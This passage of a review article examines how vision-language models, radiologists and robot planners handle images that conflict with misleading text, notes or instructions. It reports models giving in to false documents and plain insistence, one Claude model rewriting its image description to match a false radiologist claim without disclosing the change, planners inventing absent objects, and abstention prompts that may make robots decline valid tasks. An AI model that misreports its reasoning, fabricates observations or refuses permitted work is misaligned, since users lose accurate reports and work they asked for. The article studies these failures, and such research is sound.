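| Give each source its own weight | 0.69 to 0.86 |
| Also let each source change the other's influence | 0.69 to 0.86 |
| Also let the weight of the prior vary and add a constant | 0.69 to 0.87 |

The poor result for the first rule is evidence that the models blend the sources. The models also differ from the ideal observer, since adding both sources at full strength predicts their answers less well. More complicated rules barely improve the predictions.

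The same weights also worked for other kinds of damage. Barua and colleagues blacked out parts of the pictures and rewrote the passages to support their answers more weakly. The old weights predicted the results almost as well as newly fitted ones, with R² never more than 0.021 lower. This suggests that the weights describe more than how the models react to blur and scrambled words.

### Following the text while weighting the image more

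A model can give the image a higher weight and still follow the text, because the weight multiplies the evidence. If the text evidence is strong enough, it wins despite a smaller weight. This happened with Qwen3.5-4B, as the averages for undamaged pictures and passages show:

| Pictures | Text evidence × weight | Image evidence × weight (sign removed) |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents | 4.4 × 0.54 = 2.4 | 3.0 × 0.82 = 2.5 |
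| Everyday photographs | 6.1 × 0.43 = 2.6 | 3.0 × 0.76 = 2.3 |
| Other real-world scenes | 4.8 × 0.48 = 2.3 | 1.7 × 0.71 = 1.2 |

The image has the larger weight in every row. In the last row, the text still contributes almost twice as much as the image, because the image alone changes the model's output so little. The weights suggest that Qwen3.5-4B has a bias towards images with both street scenes and documents, but gets less information from the street scenes. Answer counts alone would suggest a bias towards text with street scenes and no such bias with documents.

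Across the four models, undamaged passages supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the pictures, partly because the passages state the answer outright, while a model has to work it out from a picture. Barua and colleagues conclude that this stronger text evidence largely explains the "blind faith" result, and that reports of models following text are compatible with reports of models following images.

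This reconciles the reports, but it doesn't show that the models trust text the right amount, because the formula takes each model's own evidence as given. If a model accepts almost any passage, the formula counts those passages as strong evidence. To judge whether e_T is too high, we would need to know how often such passages are true.

The form of the evidence may also matter. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) gave models the same evidence either as text or as an image. Commercial models tended to follow it more often when it was an image, and LLaVA models when it was text. GPT-4o followed the image version more often on one set of questions and the text version more often on another.

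The weight a model gives to the picture and the passage may also depend on which comes first. Barua and colleagues always put the picture first, and *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) warns that a fixed order can make a position effect look like reliance on text. The direction of the effect isn't settled. Deng and colleagues found that one model, Phi-3.5, followed the text more when the text came first, while in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* most open models followed the text more when the image came first.

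### Trust in the document or a liking for the answer

Basavaraj and Chandel applied the same additive idea to documents like those a search might return. They used 2,000 of the 200,000 questions in their benchmark, GIB-200K, which asks about objects, colours and positions in photographs. They made false documents by changing the key word in a true one to a close alternative, so that a caption might name the wrong animal. None of the four open models they tested gave either the picture or the document its full weight, and only Qwen2-VL came close to balancing them.

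A model might also give the false answer because it favours that answer, whether it appears in the picture or the document. To test for this, Basavaraj and Chandel paired each question with a swapped version. In the first version, the picture shows a cat and the document mentions a dog. In the second, the picture shows a dog and the document mentions a cat. A model that relies on text should answer "dog" and then "cat", and one that relies on images should do the opposite. A model that answers "dog" both times has followed the document in the first version and the picture in the second.

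| Model | Text weight ÷ image weight | Text both times | Image both times | Same answer both times | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 1.32 | 56% | 16% | 28% | 71% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 1.23 | 41% | 19% | 41% | 62% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.94 | 18% | 47% | 35% | 48% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.68 | 15% | 52% | 33% | 35% |

Basavaraj and Chandel attribute the "same answer" pairs to a bias toward one concept. That is probably too strong, because the two questions in a pair use different photographs. If the cat is hard to make out and the dog is clear, a sensible observer could also answer "dog" twice. The 28 to 41% is better read as an upper limit on what such a bias could explain. Even so, a test without swapped pairs would count many of these answers as trust in the document.

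The last column covers the questions that a model answered correctly with the picture and a true document. It gives the share where the model switched to the false answer when the document was false. Basavaraj and Chandel call this a "grounding illusion", because the original answers seemed to come from the picture but changed when the document was false.

Some of those answers may never have come from the picture. The models were right 92 to 94% of the time with a true document, but their results imply that they would be right only about 68 to 75% of the time from the picture alone. Questions they couldn't answer from the picture might account for much of InternVL3's 35%, but they can't account for most of the smaller LLaVA model's 71%, because that model got only about a third of all the questions wrong without a document.

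### Comparing the answer with and without the document

Basavaraj and Chandel also tested a check that needs no training. The software runs the model on the question twice, once with the document and once without it. If the answers differ, the software can use the answer from the picture alone, keep whichever answer the model was more confident in, or abstain. The table gives the range across the four models in two situations.

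| Response when the answers differ | False document, clear picture | True document, heavily blurred picture |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the answer given with the document | 24–54% correct | 95–97% correct |
| Use the answer from the picture alone | 68–75% correct | 44–50% correct |
| Use the more confident answer | about 45–65% correct | 86–94% correct |
| Abstain | 66–82% correct, on the 35–62% answered | 92–97% correct, on the 46–51% answered |

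Falling back on the picture works well when the document is false and the picture is clear. When the picture is heavily blurred, it replaces mostly correct answers with ones that are little better than guesses. The check detects only that the document changed the answer, which happens both when the document misleads the model and when it supplies something the model couldn't see.

Whether the fallback is worthwhile therefore depends on what the system usually encounters. With InternVL3, the fallback gained 19 points when the document was false and the picture clear, but lost 53 when the document was true and the picture blurred. If these were the only two situations, the first would have to be almost three times as common as the second for the fallback to help overall. Using the more confident answer gained less but lost only 3 to 9 points under blur, so it is safer when nobody knows how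 common each situation is.

The photo archive's software could therefore measure sharpness first and treat a changed answer as a reason to distrust the catalogue entry only if the photograph is sharp. Basavaraj and Chandel recommend the check as a warning signal for systems with good images, not as a general fix.

### Larger models and plain insistence

Barua and colleagues' main results come from models with roughly 3 to 10 billion parameters, and they repeated the analysis on models of up to 12 billion. Basavaraj and Chandel's four models have at most 8 billion. All of these models are open and small by current standards. Fitting the weights requires the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, which companies don't always provide.

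Misleading text also affects larger commercial models. Basavaraj and Chandel tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on 500 questions without fitting weights. Its accuracy fell from 97% with true documents to 60% with false ones, and it changed 34% of its correct answers, about the same share as InternVL3. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) tested models on misleading text inside the scene itself, and all of them were affected, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. The largest Qwen3-VL model tested did better than a smaller one on the original pictures but worse when the text was misleading.

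Text can mislead a model even without a supporting reason. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, built a test called ConText-VQA from 920 questions that all eleven of their models could answer correctly. They sent the models messages in favour of a tempting wrong answer. Some messages contained an argument, a claim of expertise or an appeal to emotion, while others contained only insistence. After one message, average accuracy fell from 100% to about 52%.

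GPT-4o still answered 80 to 87% of the questions correctly after the more elaborate messages, but only 26% after plain insistence. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a similar but smaller drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions makes commercial models give in to insistence. The elaborate messages may also have been easier to reject because they described details, such as a bird's folded wings, that the models could check against the picture. A reminder to examine the image raised the four commercial models' accuracy by 4 to 9 points on average. Zhang and colleagues had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so these results may not apply to models that reason before they answer.

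### Answers that leave no room for the conflict

Barua and colleagues' score compares two answers, "blue" and "grey", so a model that would have replied "the passage says grey, but the picture shows blue" still counts as favouring one of them. Basavaraj and Chandel required models to choose between two options or answer in a single word or phrase. These formats let researchers measure how much weight a model gives to the passage and to the picture, but they exclude replies that point out the contradiction, which would often be the most useful to a person.

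The score doesn't perfectly predict what a model would choose, either. When Barua and colleagues let the models reason before picking one of the two answers, the choice agreed with the score 75 to 82% of the time. That comparison left out the 20 to 25% of cases in which a model's choice changed with the order of the options.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues let models answer "Mismatch" when two sources conflicted. Half of the pairs contained a conflict, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. With a simple instruction to report contradictions, GPT-4o was right 87% of the time on convexity and 68% on network connections. Its accuracy on network connections rose to 81% when it solved the problem separately from each source and then compared the answers. Qwen2-VL-72B scored between 49% and 55% on the three maths tasks regardless of method. Permission to report a conflict therefore does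 little for a model that can't solve the problem from each source separately.

Some models may register a conflict without mentioning it in their answers. Nguyen, Michaels and colleagues (2025) found in *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models* that a simple classifier could detect conflicts from the middle layers of one open model, LLaVA-OV-7B. The attention patterns linked to detecting a conflict also differed from those linked to resolving it. A developer with access to those layers could use such a classifier to flag the blue bus for a person to check, even if the model had just answered "red".

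## Chest X-rays read alongside a misleading clinical note

In most of the tests so far, researchers wrote the text to mislead. The text a radiologist receives is usually true, and radiologists want it. A request for a chest X-ray gives the reason for the examination, such as a fever and a cough, and the patient's file may hold earlier X-rays and reports.

*The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies. Most of the 16 that looked at accuracy found that clinical information improved it. In one, seven readers looking for subtle fractures and dislocations got 72% of cases right when the request named only the injured part, such as a hand, and 80% when it gave the exact location of the symptoms. Two studies found no effect, and the evidence is of middling quality, with a median score of 4 out of 9 on the reviewers' checklist.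 In a later study of cancer scans, *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* (2022), three radiologists' accuracy in detecting primary tumours rose from 77% to 87% when they had the clinical information, and the least experienced gained the most.

A history can direct the search to the right place. It is also separate evidence, because a blurred X-ray doesn't change whether the patient has a fever. Errors in the history are therefore mostly independent of errors in the image, and an ideal observer can add evidence from two sources when their errors are independent.

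A wrong or suggestive history does harm, though. In one experiment in the review by Castillo and colleagues, readers found 38% of abnormalities on chest X-rays when the history was unrelated and 84% when it hinted at the abnormality. But all nine of their false alarms were abnormalities that the history had suggested. In another experiment, the request contained incorrect information in five cases, and reports became less accurate in three of them. A third used ambiguous X-rays of children. When the history suggested bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways, radiologists reported significantly more signs of it on the normal X-rays.

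An AI system that ignored the text would avoid these errors but lose the benefit of accurate text. The harder task is to use a history or note when it is right and disregard it when the image shows it is wrong.

### Ten models and 240 chest X-rays

In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) built a test of this from 240 cases in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports. For each X-ray, a radiologist confirmed the main finding, such as pneumonia or fluid around a lung, chose a second finding that was plausible but wrong, and then prepared or checked matching pieces of accurate and misleading context.

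The three kinds of written context were the clinical indication (the reason for the examination), the report on an earlier X-ray, and a preliminary note on the current X-ray. For the misleading versions, the radiologist rewrote the text to suggest the wrong finding but kept the other details. The visual context was either an earlier X-ray or an arrow on the current one. The misleading earlier X-ray came from a different patient who had the wrong finding, and the misleading arrow pointed away from the real finding.

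Ten VLMs had to choose one of twelve labels, eleven findings and "No Finding", by replying with a single letter. They first saw the X-ray alone, then the X-ray with each piece of context. Lee and colleagues calculated two rates from the answers:

switch-to-wrong rate = (cases right from the image alone but wrong with the context) ÷ (cases right from the image alone)

context-aligned error rate = (switched cases where the model chose the finding that the context suggested) ÷ (all switched cases)

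GPT-5.5, for example, was right about 73 of the X-rays from the image alone. In a later run with misleading preliminary notes, it got 56 of those 73 wrong, a switch-to-wrong rate of 77%. The second rate separates a model that follows the note from one that changes its answer at random. These are the averages across the ten models:

| Context | Switched to wrong, accurate context | Switched to wrong, misleading context | Misleading switches that chose the suggested finding |
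|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Clinical indication | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow on the X-ray | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

The misleading note had by far the strongest effect. Models changed 78.1% of their correct answers when given the note, and 85.3% of those changes were to the finding it suggested. Misleading pictures also changed many answers, but seldom to the suggested finding. That may be partly because the pictures suggested it less clearly. Nobody checked whether a reader could identify the suggested finding from the other patient's X-ray alone.

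The models' answers were unstable even when the added context was accurate. An earlier X-ray of the same patient made models abandon 29% of their correct answers, nearly as many as an X-ray of somebody else. Some of those switches may be reasonable, since an earlier X-ray or report describes the patient's lungs as they were then. But that doesn't explain why models abandoned 42% of their correct answers when an arrow pointed at the finding.

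### Whether the models were wrong to follow the note

The models were poor at reading the X-rays even without a misleading note. From the image alone, their accuracy ranged from 8.3% to 35.8%, and picking one of twelve labels at random would give 8.3%. The weakest model, Llama 3.2, got 20 cases right, which is what guessing would produce. So when a model dropped a correct answer after reading a false note, that answer may have been a lucky guess, and the switch doesn't show that the model overruled what it saw.

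The labels account for some of the low scores. For instance, the list included both lung opacity and consolidation, which is one kind of lung opacity. A second radiologist checked 51 of the cases, confirmed the main finding in 43, was unsure about six and had concerns about two.

For a reader this weak, the note may be the better source. Suppose that a model is right 30% of the time from the image and that notes are right 70% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that each wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the other eleven labels. If all twelve labels are equally common, then when the note and the model's own reading disagree:

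odds in favour of the note = (0.7 ÷ 0.3) ÷ (0.3 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 5.4 to 1

An ideal observer that knew only these averages would always follow the note. Every false note would then turn a correct reading into a wrong one, giving a switch-to-wrong rate of 100%.

The accuracy figures from Lee and colleagues also show how often notes would have to be accurate for a model to do better with them than without them. The last column of this table is calculated from the other three.

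| Model | Image only | With accurate note | With misleading note | Share of accurate notes needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Reason-CXR-3B | 35.8% | 58.8% | 20.4% | 40% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 31.7% | 64.6% | 12.1% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4% | 70.8% | 10.8% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.3% | 68.8% | 10.4% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.2% | 66.2% | 11.7% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 | 8.3% | 58.3% | 3.3% | 9% |

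None of the ten models needed more than 40% of notes to be accurate. Real drafts are probably accurate more often than that. The review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026) cites a large study in which readers accepted 70.5% of chest X-ray reports drafted by AI, compared with 73.3% of those written by radiologists.

The calculation may overstate how much the notes help, because the accurate ones came from the final report on the same X-ray and so contained the answer. Real drafts may be vaguer. The calculation also counts every mistake equally, although missing a collapsed lung is usually worse than mislabeling a shadow.

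Still, the models performed poorly. Even with an accurate note, GPT-5.5 gave the right label only 71% of the time. If 90% of notes were accurate, it would be right about 65% of the time, while software that copied the finding from the note would be right 90% of the time. One reason to have a model read the X-ray is to check somebody else's draft, and a model that drops most of its correct readings when the draft disagrees is of little use for that.

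A better test would measure whether a model resists a false note more often when it can read the X-ray clearly. The two rates can't show this because they don't distinguish a confident reading from a lucky guess. The format also didn't let the models report that the note and the X-ray disagreed. The three commercial models ran with minimal reasoning, and stronger models have been released since, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length or to the newer ones.

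### Reports swapped between patients

An easier question removes some of these doubts. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked eight models only whether a chest X-ray was normal or abnormal. Half of the 1,000 X-rays were abnormal, so guessing would score 50%. To create a conflict, they replaced an X-ray's text with text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. The table shows accuracy for four of the models.

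| Model | X-ray with its own text | Text only | X-ray only | X-ray with opposite text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 83% | 67% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 83% | 68% | 17% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 81% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78% | 78% | 50% | 20% |

Swapping the X-ray and keeping the text hardly changed the answers. GPT-5 still gave the diagnosis that matched the text 82% of the time.

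The models scored high with the text alone, which suggests that the text often contained the answer. The paper calls the text the patient's history in one place and the report on the X-ray in another, and a report normally states what the radiologist found. If the text did often contain the answer, the models had good reason to rely on it. GPT-5's odds of being right were about 2 to 1 from the X-ray and 5 to 1 from the text, so on average it should have sided with the text.

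Averages hide differences between individual X-rays, though. GPT-5 scored well above chance on the X-rays, so it could presumably read some of them clearly, and on those it should have trusted the image over the text. There is hardly any sign that it did. A model that ignored the X-ray completely and got 83% right from accurate text would get about 17% right from opposite text, and GPT-5 got 18%. The two open models scored no better than chance on the X-rays alone, so siding with the text was the only sensible policy for them.

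The stronger models were better at ignoring text that had nothing to do with the chest. Restrepo and colleagues added up to five invented earlier reports, such as a brain scan and a knee X-ray, whose results were normal when the chest was abnormal and abnormal when it was normal. With all five, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86% to 84% and LLaVA-1.5's from 79% to 66%. GPT-5 apparently recognized that these reports were irrelevant, even though it didn't use the X-ray to detect false reports about the chest.

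### Radiologists given wrong advice by an AI

People also give up correct readings. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues ran the best-known radiology experiment on it, published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

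Inexperienced radiologists graded 80% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% and 46% correctly. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) cautions against applying these numbers to practice, because no real AI was involved. The radiologists had also just seen the supposed AI get ten out of ten, so some of their trust was reasonable.

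*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested how a commercial AI affected breast-screening readers. Ten readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with the AI's marks on the screen. Fourteen of the mammograms showed cancers that the AI had missed. The median share of these cancers that readers caught fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking showed that the readers also looked at slightly fewer points per second.

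Automation bias doesn't explain all of this study's results. On 14 healthy mammograms that the AI wrongly marked as suspicious, the readers' specificity (the share they correctly passed as healthy) rose from 21% in the first round, without AI, to 39% in the second, with it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes one of these mammograms, on which the AI displayed three false marks. The number of readers who wrongly marked something on it fell from six to two, but should have risen if they were following the AI. The readers seem to have become less willing to call anything suspicious in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity whatever the AI displayed. No group read the cases twice without AI, so the study can't separate this change from the AI's influence.

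Experience offers some protection against being misled. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), an AI marked bulges that weren't there on blood vessels in brain scans. In 30 readings of these scans, inexperienced readers rated 19 as unremarkable without the AI but only 7 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times.

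People, like models, can read an image correctly and still act on wrong information. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested trainee radiologists with wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they graded the image correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

But a person who agrees with a wrong AI may already have been wrong without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. In 93 of the 5,264 diagnoses made with AI, the pathologist gave the same wrong answer as the model. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, and in the other 12 they had abandoned a correct diagnosis. Over the whole trial, 477 diagnoses went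 from wrong to right. The AI's errors did so little damage partly because it was wrong in only 2.3% of cases, whereas 30% of the later suggestions were wrong in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. MC-CXR's switch-to-wrong rate leaves out answers that were already wrong, because it counts only the cases that a model first got right.

### Reading the image before the text

A radiologist can study the image and record a finding before opening the history or the AI's output. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, a 2026 column by Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recommends this order as the easiest protection against anchoring on another reader's answer. He also advises radiologists to write a line whenever they and the AI disagree, so that their department can learn where its tool fails.

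In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), people reading X-rays gave a first answer before seeing an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. These losses are far smaller than those in the mammography experiments. Answering first may be why, but the tasks and readers differed too much to conclude that.

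When a reader has given a first answer, we can also ask why they changed it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainees changed their grade about equally often because the AI had pointed out something they had missed and because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, they did so mainly out of trust. A reader who looks again has new evidence from the image, which a reader who simply defers to the AI lacks.

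Reading the image before the clinical history can lower accuracy. In a 1994 experiment that Castillo and colleagues describe, nine readers looked at 64 X-rays of children's chests and abdomens. The researchers measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Readers scored 0.745 when they had the history before they looked and 0.693 when they got it afterwards. Without any history they scored 0.675, which wasn't significantly lower than with the late history. The late history probably helped less because a history seems to work mainly by guiding the search, which was already over.

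This suggests treating facts about the patient differently from opinions about the image. A fever or the site of a pain is independent evidence, and the reader could be given it before seeing the image. A draft note or an AI's output is another reading of the same image, and it may be more useful after the reader has formed their own. None of these experiments tested that order.

### Trying the same order on models

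Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, tested the fixed order on four of Anthropic's Claude models. Each model answered up to 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. After committing to an answer, it received a false finding and answered again. In one version, the finding came from an image-analysis tool that the model could choose to call. In the other, it was a sentence in the conversation attributed to a radiologist.

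Committing to an answer first gave the models little protection against the radiologist's supposed opinion. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model, reversed 10 of its 13 correct answers after seeing that opinion, but only one after seeing the tool's result. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest, reversed 16 of its 18 correct answers after the opinion and 15 after the tool's result. Roy and colleagues had expected the source to make no difference, because Gaube and colleagues had found that clinicians did equally badly with wrong advice whether it supposedly came from a person or an AI.

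The radiologist's name may not be the cause. The two findings also arrived in different formats, and in some cases a model didn't call the tool, so it never saw the tool's false finding. The test was a small pilot that covered far fewer than the 251 questions planned. It also had no condition in which a model saw the false finding before giving any answer, so it can't show whether committing to an answer first helps a little or not at all.

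Deferring to a radiologist can be sensible for a model that makes mistakes, but the explanations the models wrote afterwards are harder to defend. Claude Opus 5 first described a diaphragm with its normal domed shape. After the false claim, it said the same diaphragm had lost that shape, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". Almost none of the explanations for reversed answers mentioned a disagreement. A doctor who read only the final answer would think that the model and the radiologist had each seen the same thing.

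If a model answers from the image before it reads the note, that first answer may be useful mainly as a record. Software can store it where later text can't alter it, compare it with the second answer, and send any change to a person. Basavaraj and Chandel made the same comparison between answers with and without a document. The check is only as reliable as the model's reading of the image.

Instructions to favour the image have given mixed results. Lee and colleagues told GPT-5.5 that the current X-ray was the primary evidence, and this made no clear difference. When they told it to prefer the image if the context disagreed, switches caused by misleading notes fell from 77% to 41%. They didn't test this instruction with accurate notes, so it may have made the model ignore those too. Restrepo and colleagues tried an instruction to put the image first and saw no meaningful change.

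A stricter method is to withhold the text from the model that reads the image. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) presents a checker called RAD-LINTER, in which an image classifier scores the X-ray for nine findings without access to the report. A small language model then compares the report with those scores, not with the X-ray itself, and flags any disagreement for a clinician.

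To test whether the checker used both sources, Cheng and colleagues gave it groups of four report-score pairs. Each group matched two real reports with two sets of scores in every combination, so that two pairs agreed and two didn't. A checker that used only the report or only the scores would be right half the time. RAD-LINTER was right on 98.5% of the pairs, and a set of keyword rules on 80.5%. These figures measure how well each method detects a disagreement between the report and the scores, but not how often the report is at fault. The classifier can also be wrong, so a flag is a reason for someone to look at the X-ray again.

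### Learning when to hand a case to a clinician

If a clinician is available, a system can also learn which cases to leave to them. CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research, learns this from past cases with known outcomes. For each case, it needs the clinicians' decision and the score an existing AI gave the image, but not the image itself. It identifies the scores at which the AI was right more often than the clinicians. If a new case has one of those scores, CoDoC accepts the AI's answer. Otherwise, it defers to the clinicians.

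On a large set of British mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with the usual procedure, in which two people read each mammogram and settle any disagreement. It did this without missing more cancers, and it would have cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it outperformed both the AI and the clinicians with three of the five AI systems tested. Google DeepMind describes these settings as hypothetical. The researchers applied the method to existing records, so the results don't show how clinicians would behave if they received only cases that were difficult for the AI.

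CoDoC chooses between an AI's answer and a clinician's independent reading. In practice, the clinician may also see the AI's answer, which carries the risks found in the mammography experiments. The system in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) can therefore accept the AI's answer, defer to a radiologist who doesn't see it, or defer to one who does.

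They tested it on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI 92.3%. A system that could only choose between the AI and the unaided radiologists did no better, at 92.0%. With the third option, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and the system deferred 38% of cases. These scores aren't comparable with the much lower ones in MC-CXR, because they count a separate judgement on each of 14 findings, most of which any one patient is unlikely to have.

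The gain comes from learning which reader is best at which finding, not from recognising difficult X-rays. A version given only the name of the finding, with no information from the patient's X-ray, also reached 97.5%, and adding general image features made the best system worse. A hospital could write down what the system learned as a short table. That may be useful, but the table would give the same response to a clear X-ray and a murky one.

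Different radiologists had read different X-rays, so Sun and colleagues averaged their opinions into a single artificial expert, whereas a hospital would defer to whichever radiologist was on duty. They found similar gains on two larger collections, but there they had to simulate both the AI's answers and the answers of radiologists who had seen the AI's.

Neither system reads a clinical note, so neither can treat a conflict between the note and the X-ray as a reason to defer. A hospital could detect such conflicts with a checker like RAD-LINTER and send the flagged cases to a radiologist. The radiologist would still need to examine the X-ray before opening the note, or if the note is false, it could mislead both readers.

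## Robot arms given instructions that the scene rules out

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to fetch the red mug, but there is no red mug on the counter. The robot could say so, ask which mug the person means, look in the cupboard, bring a blue mug instead, or close its gripper on whatever is in the red mug's usual place. A robot that grabs the wrong object may knock something over before anyone notices, whereas a doctor who reads a wrong answer about an X-ray can reject it before anything happens.

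How a robot can respond to an impossible instruction depends on how it is built. Some robots use a vision-language model (VLM) to write a plan that other software carries out. Others use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which usually has no way to object in words. Researchers have given both kinds impossible instructions, and both usually tried to follow them.

### Planners that seldom decline

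In May 2026, *The Yes-Man Syndrome* introduced RoboAbstention, a benchmark that tests planners. The benchmark's creators had Claude Sonnet 4.6 list the objects in each of 1,250 images from five robotics datasets, plus a few everyday objects that were absent. They then used fixed rules to find possible problems, such as two identical bowls, and templates to turn these into 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. Six VLMs wrote what they would do in response to each instruction. Another model classified the responses as "act" or "abstain", and matched human labels on 97.5% of a sample of 200.

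The instructions fall into eight categories. The last column, calculated from the benchmark's counts, gives the average rate across the six models.

| Problem | Example | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Missing object | "Give me the rubber duck", with no duck in view | 41% |
| Personal preference | "Hand me my favorite drink" | 25% |
| Contradiction | "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" | 24% |
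| Missing capability | "Does the orange smell bad?", to a robot that can only see and grip | 18% |
| Too little information | "Move that over there" | 12% |
| Goal already met | "Turn off the monitor", when it is off | 12% |
| Physically impossible | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | 9% |
| Ambiguous object | "Move the wooden block", with several in view | 3% |

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for planning robot tasks, abstained on 16.5%. When an instruction named a missing object, such as a red mug, it abstained 32% of the time and made a plan the rest of the time.

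More reasoning made GPT-5.4 Mini worse at declining impossible instructions. Its abstention rate on missing objects fell from 12.7% with no reasoning to 4.6% at the highest setting. The benchmark's creators suggest that extra deliberation helps a model think of workarounds when it should notice that the task can't be done.

Some of the responses that count as failures are reasonable, though. GPT-5.4 failed to abstain on roughly 5,300 instructions, and for 287 of them it proposed searching for the missing object and then picking it up. A person asked for a mug that isn't on the counter might also open the cupboard. A much more common response was to pick any one of several similar blocks, which may be fine if the user doesn't care which block moves. Inventing objects is harder to excuse. In 430 cases, GPT-5.4 named a target that wasn't in the image, such as a red card beside a box, and described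 handing it over.

The standard prompt also explains part of the low scores. It told the models to respond with what they would do to complete the task and to be "action-oriented", and it didn't mention declining as an option. A second prompt, tested on a subset of 1,000 instructions, added a policy that listed when to abstain and gave an example from each category. With this policy, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 abstained 93.6% of the time, compared with 18.2% under the standard prompt on the same subset. GPT-5.4 Mini rose from 15.4% to 88.6%. These models could evidently spot most of the problems once the prompt listed what to look for.

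### A benchmark that constant refusal would win

Every scored instruction in RoboAbstention calls for abstention, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often models refuse valid instructions. A planner that refused everything would score 100%. The improved prompt did include one example of a task the robot should carry out, but nobody tested whether the models still did such tasks. The rise to 93.6% could reflect better judgement, a general reluctance to act, or both.

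The difference matters because most instructions in a real kitchen are valid. Consider a hypothetical robot that receives 1,000 instructions, 50 of them faulty. At the benchmark's rates, the improved prompt would raise the number of faulty instructions it declines from about 9 to about 47. If the prompt also made the robot decline 1% of valid instructions, the robot would wrongly decline about 10. At 10%, it would wrongly decline 95, which would be two-thirds of everything it declined. The published scores are compatible with either rate.

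### Arms that fail while still trying

In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested VLAs on valid instructions as well as ones that nobody could carry out. To create the second kind, they kept the scenes from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects, and changed the instructions. Some of the new instructions contradicted themselves, and others named an absent object, assumed a false spatial relation or asked for something physically impossible. They ran each of the 1,413 resulting conflicts with and without an added prompt to check the task's premises, for a total of 2,826 tasks.

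Each run with an invalid instruction is paired with one in which the same model starts from the same position and receives the valid instruction. The paired run shows whether the model can do the task and how it moves when it does. Across eight VLAs, invalid instructions lowered the arm's completion rate for the original task by 17 to 56 percentage points. When the instruction named an absent object, the case closest to the red mug, the average rate fell only from 90% to 64%. In most of those runs, the arm still did the original task with the original object, although the instruction had named a different one.

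An arm can fail to complete a task because it reaches for the object and misses, so failure doesn't always mean refusal. Hou and colleagues use the term "Failed Persistence" for cases where the arm pursues the task but doesn't complete it. To look for these cases, they took the pairs in which the arm succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the invalid one, and compared the arm's movements.

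One of their measures is the target approach ratio:

target approach ratio = (how much closer the gripper got to the object with the invalid instruction) ÷ (how much closer it got with the valid one)

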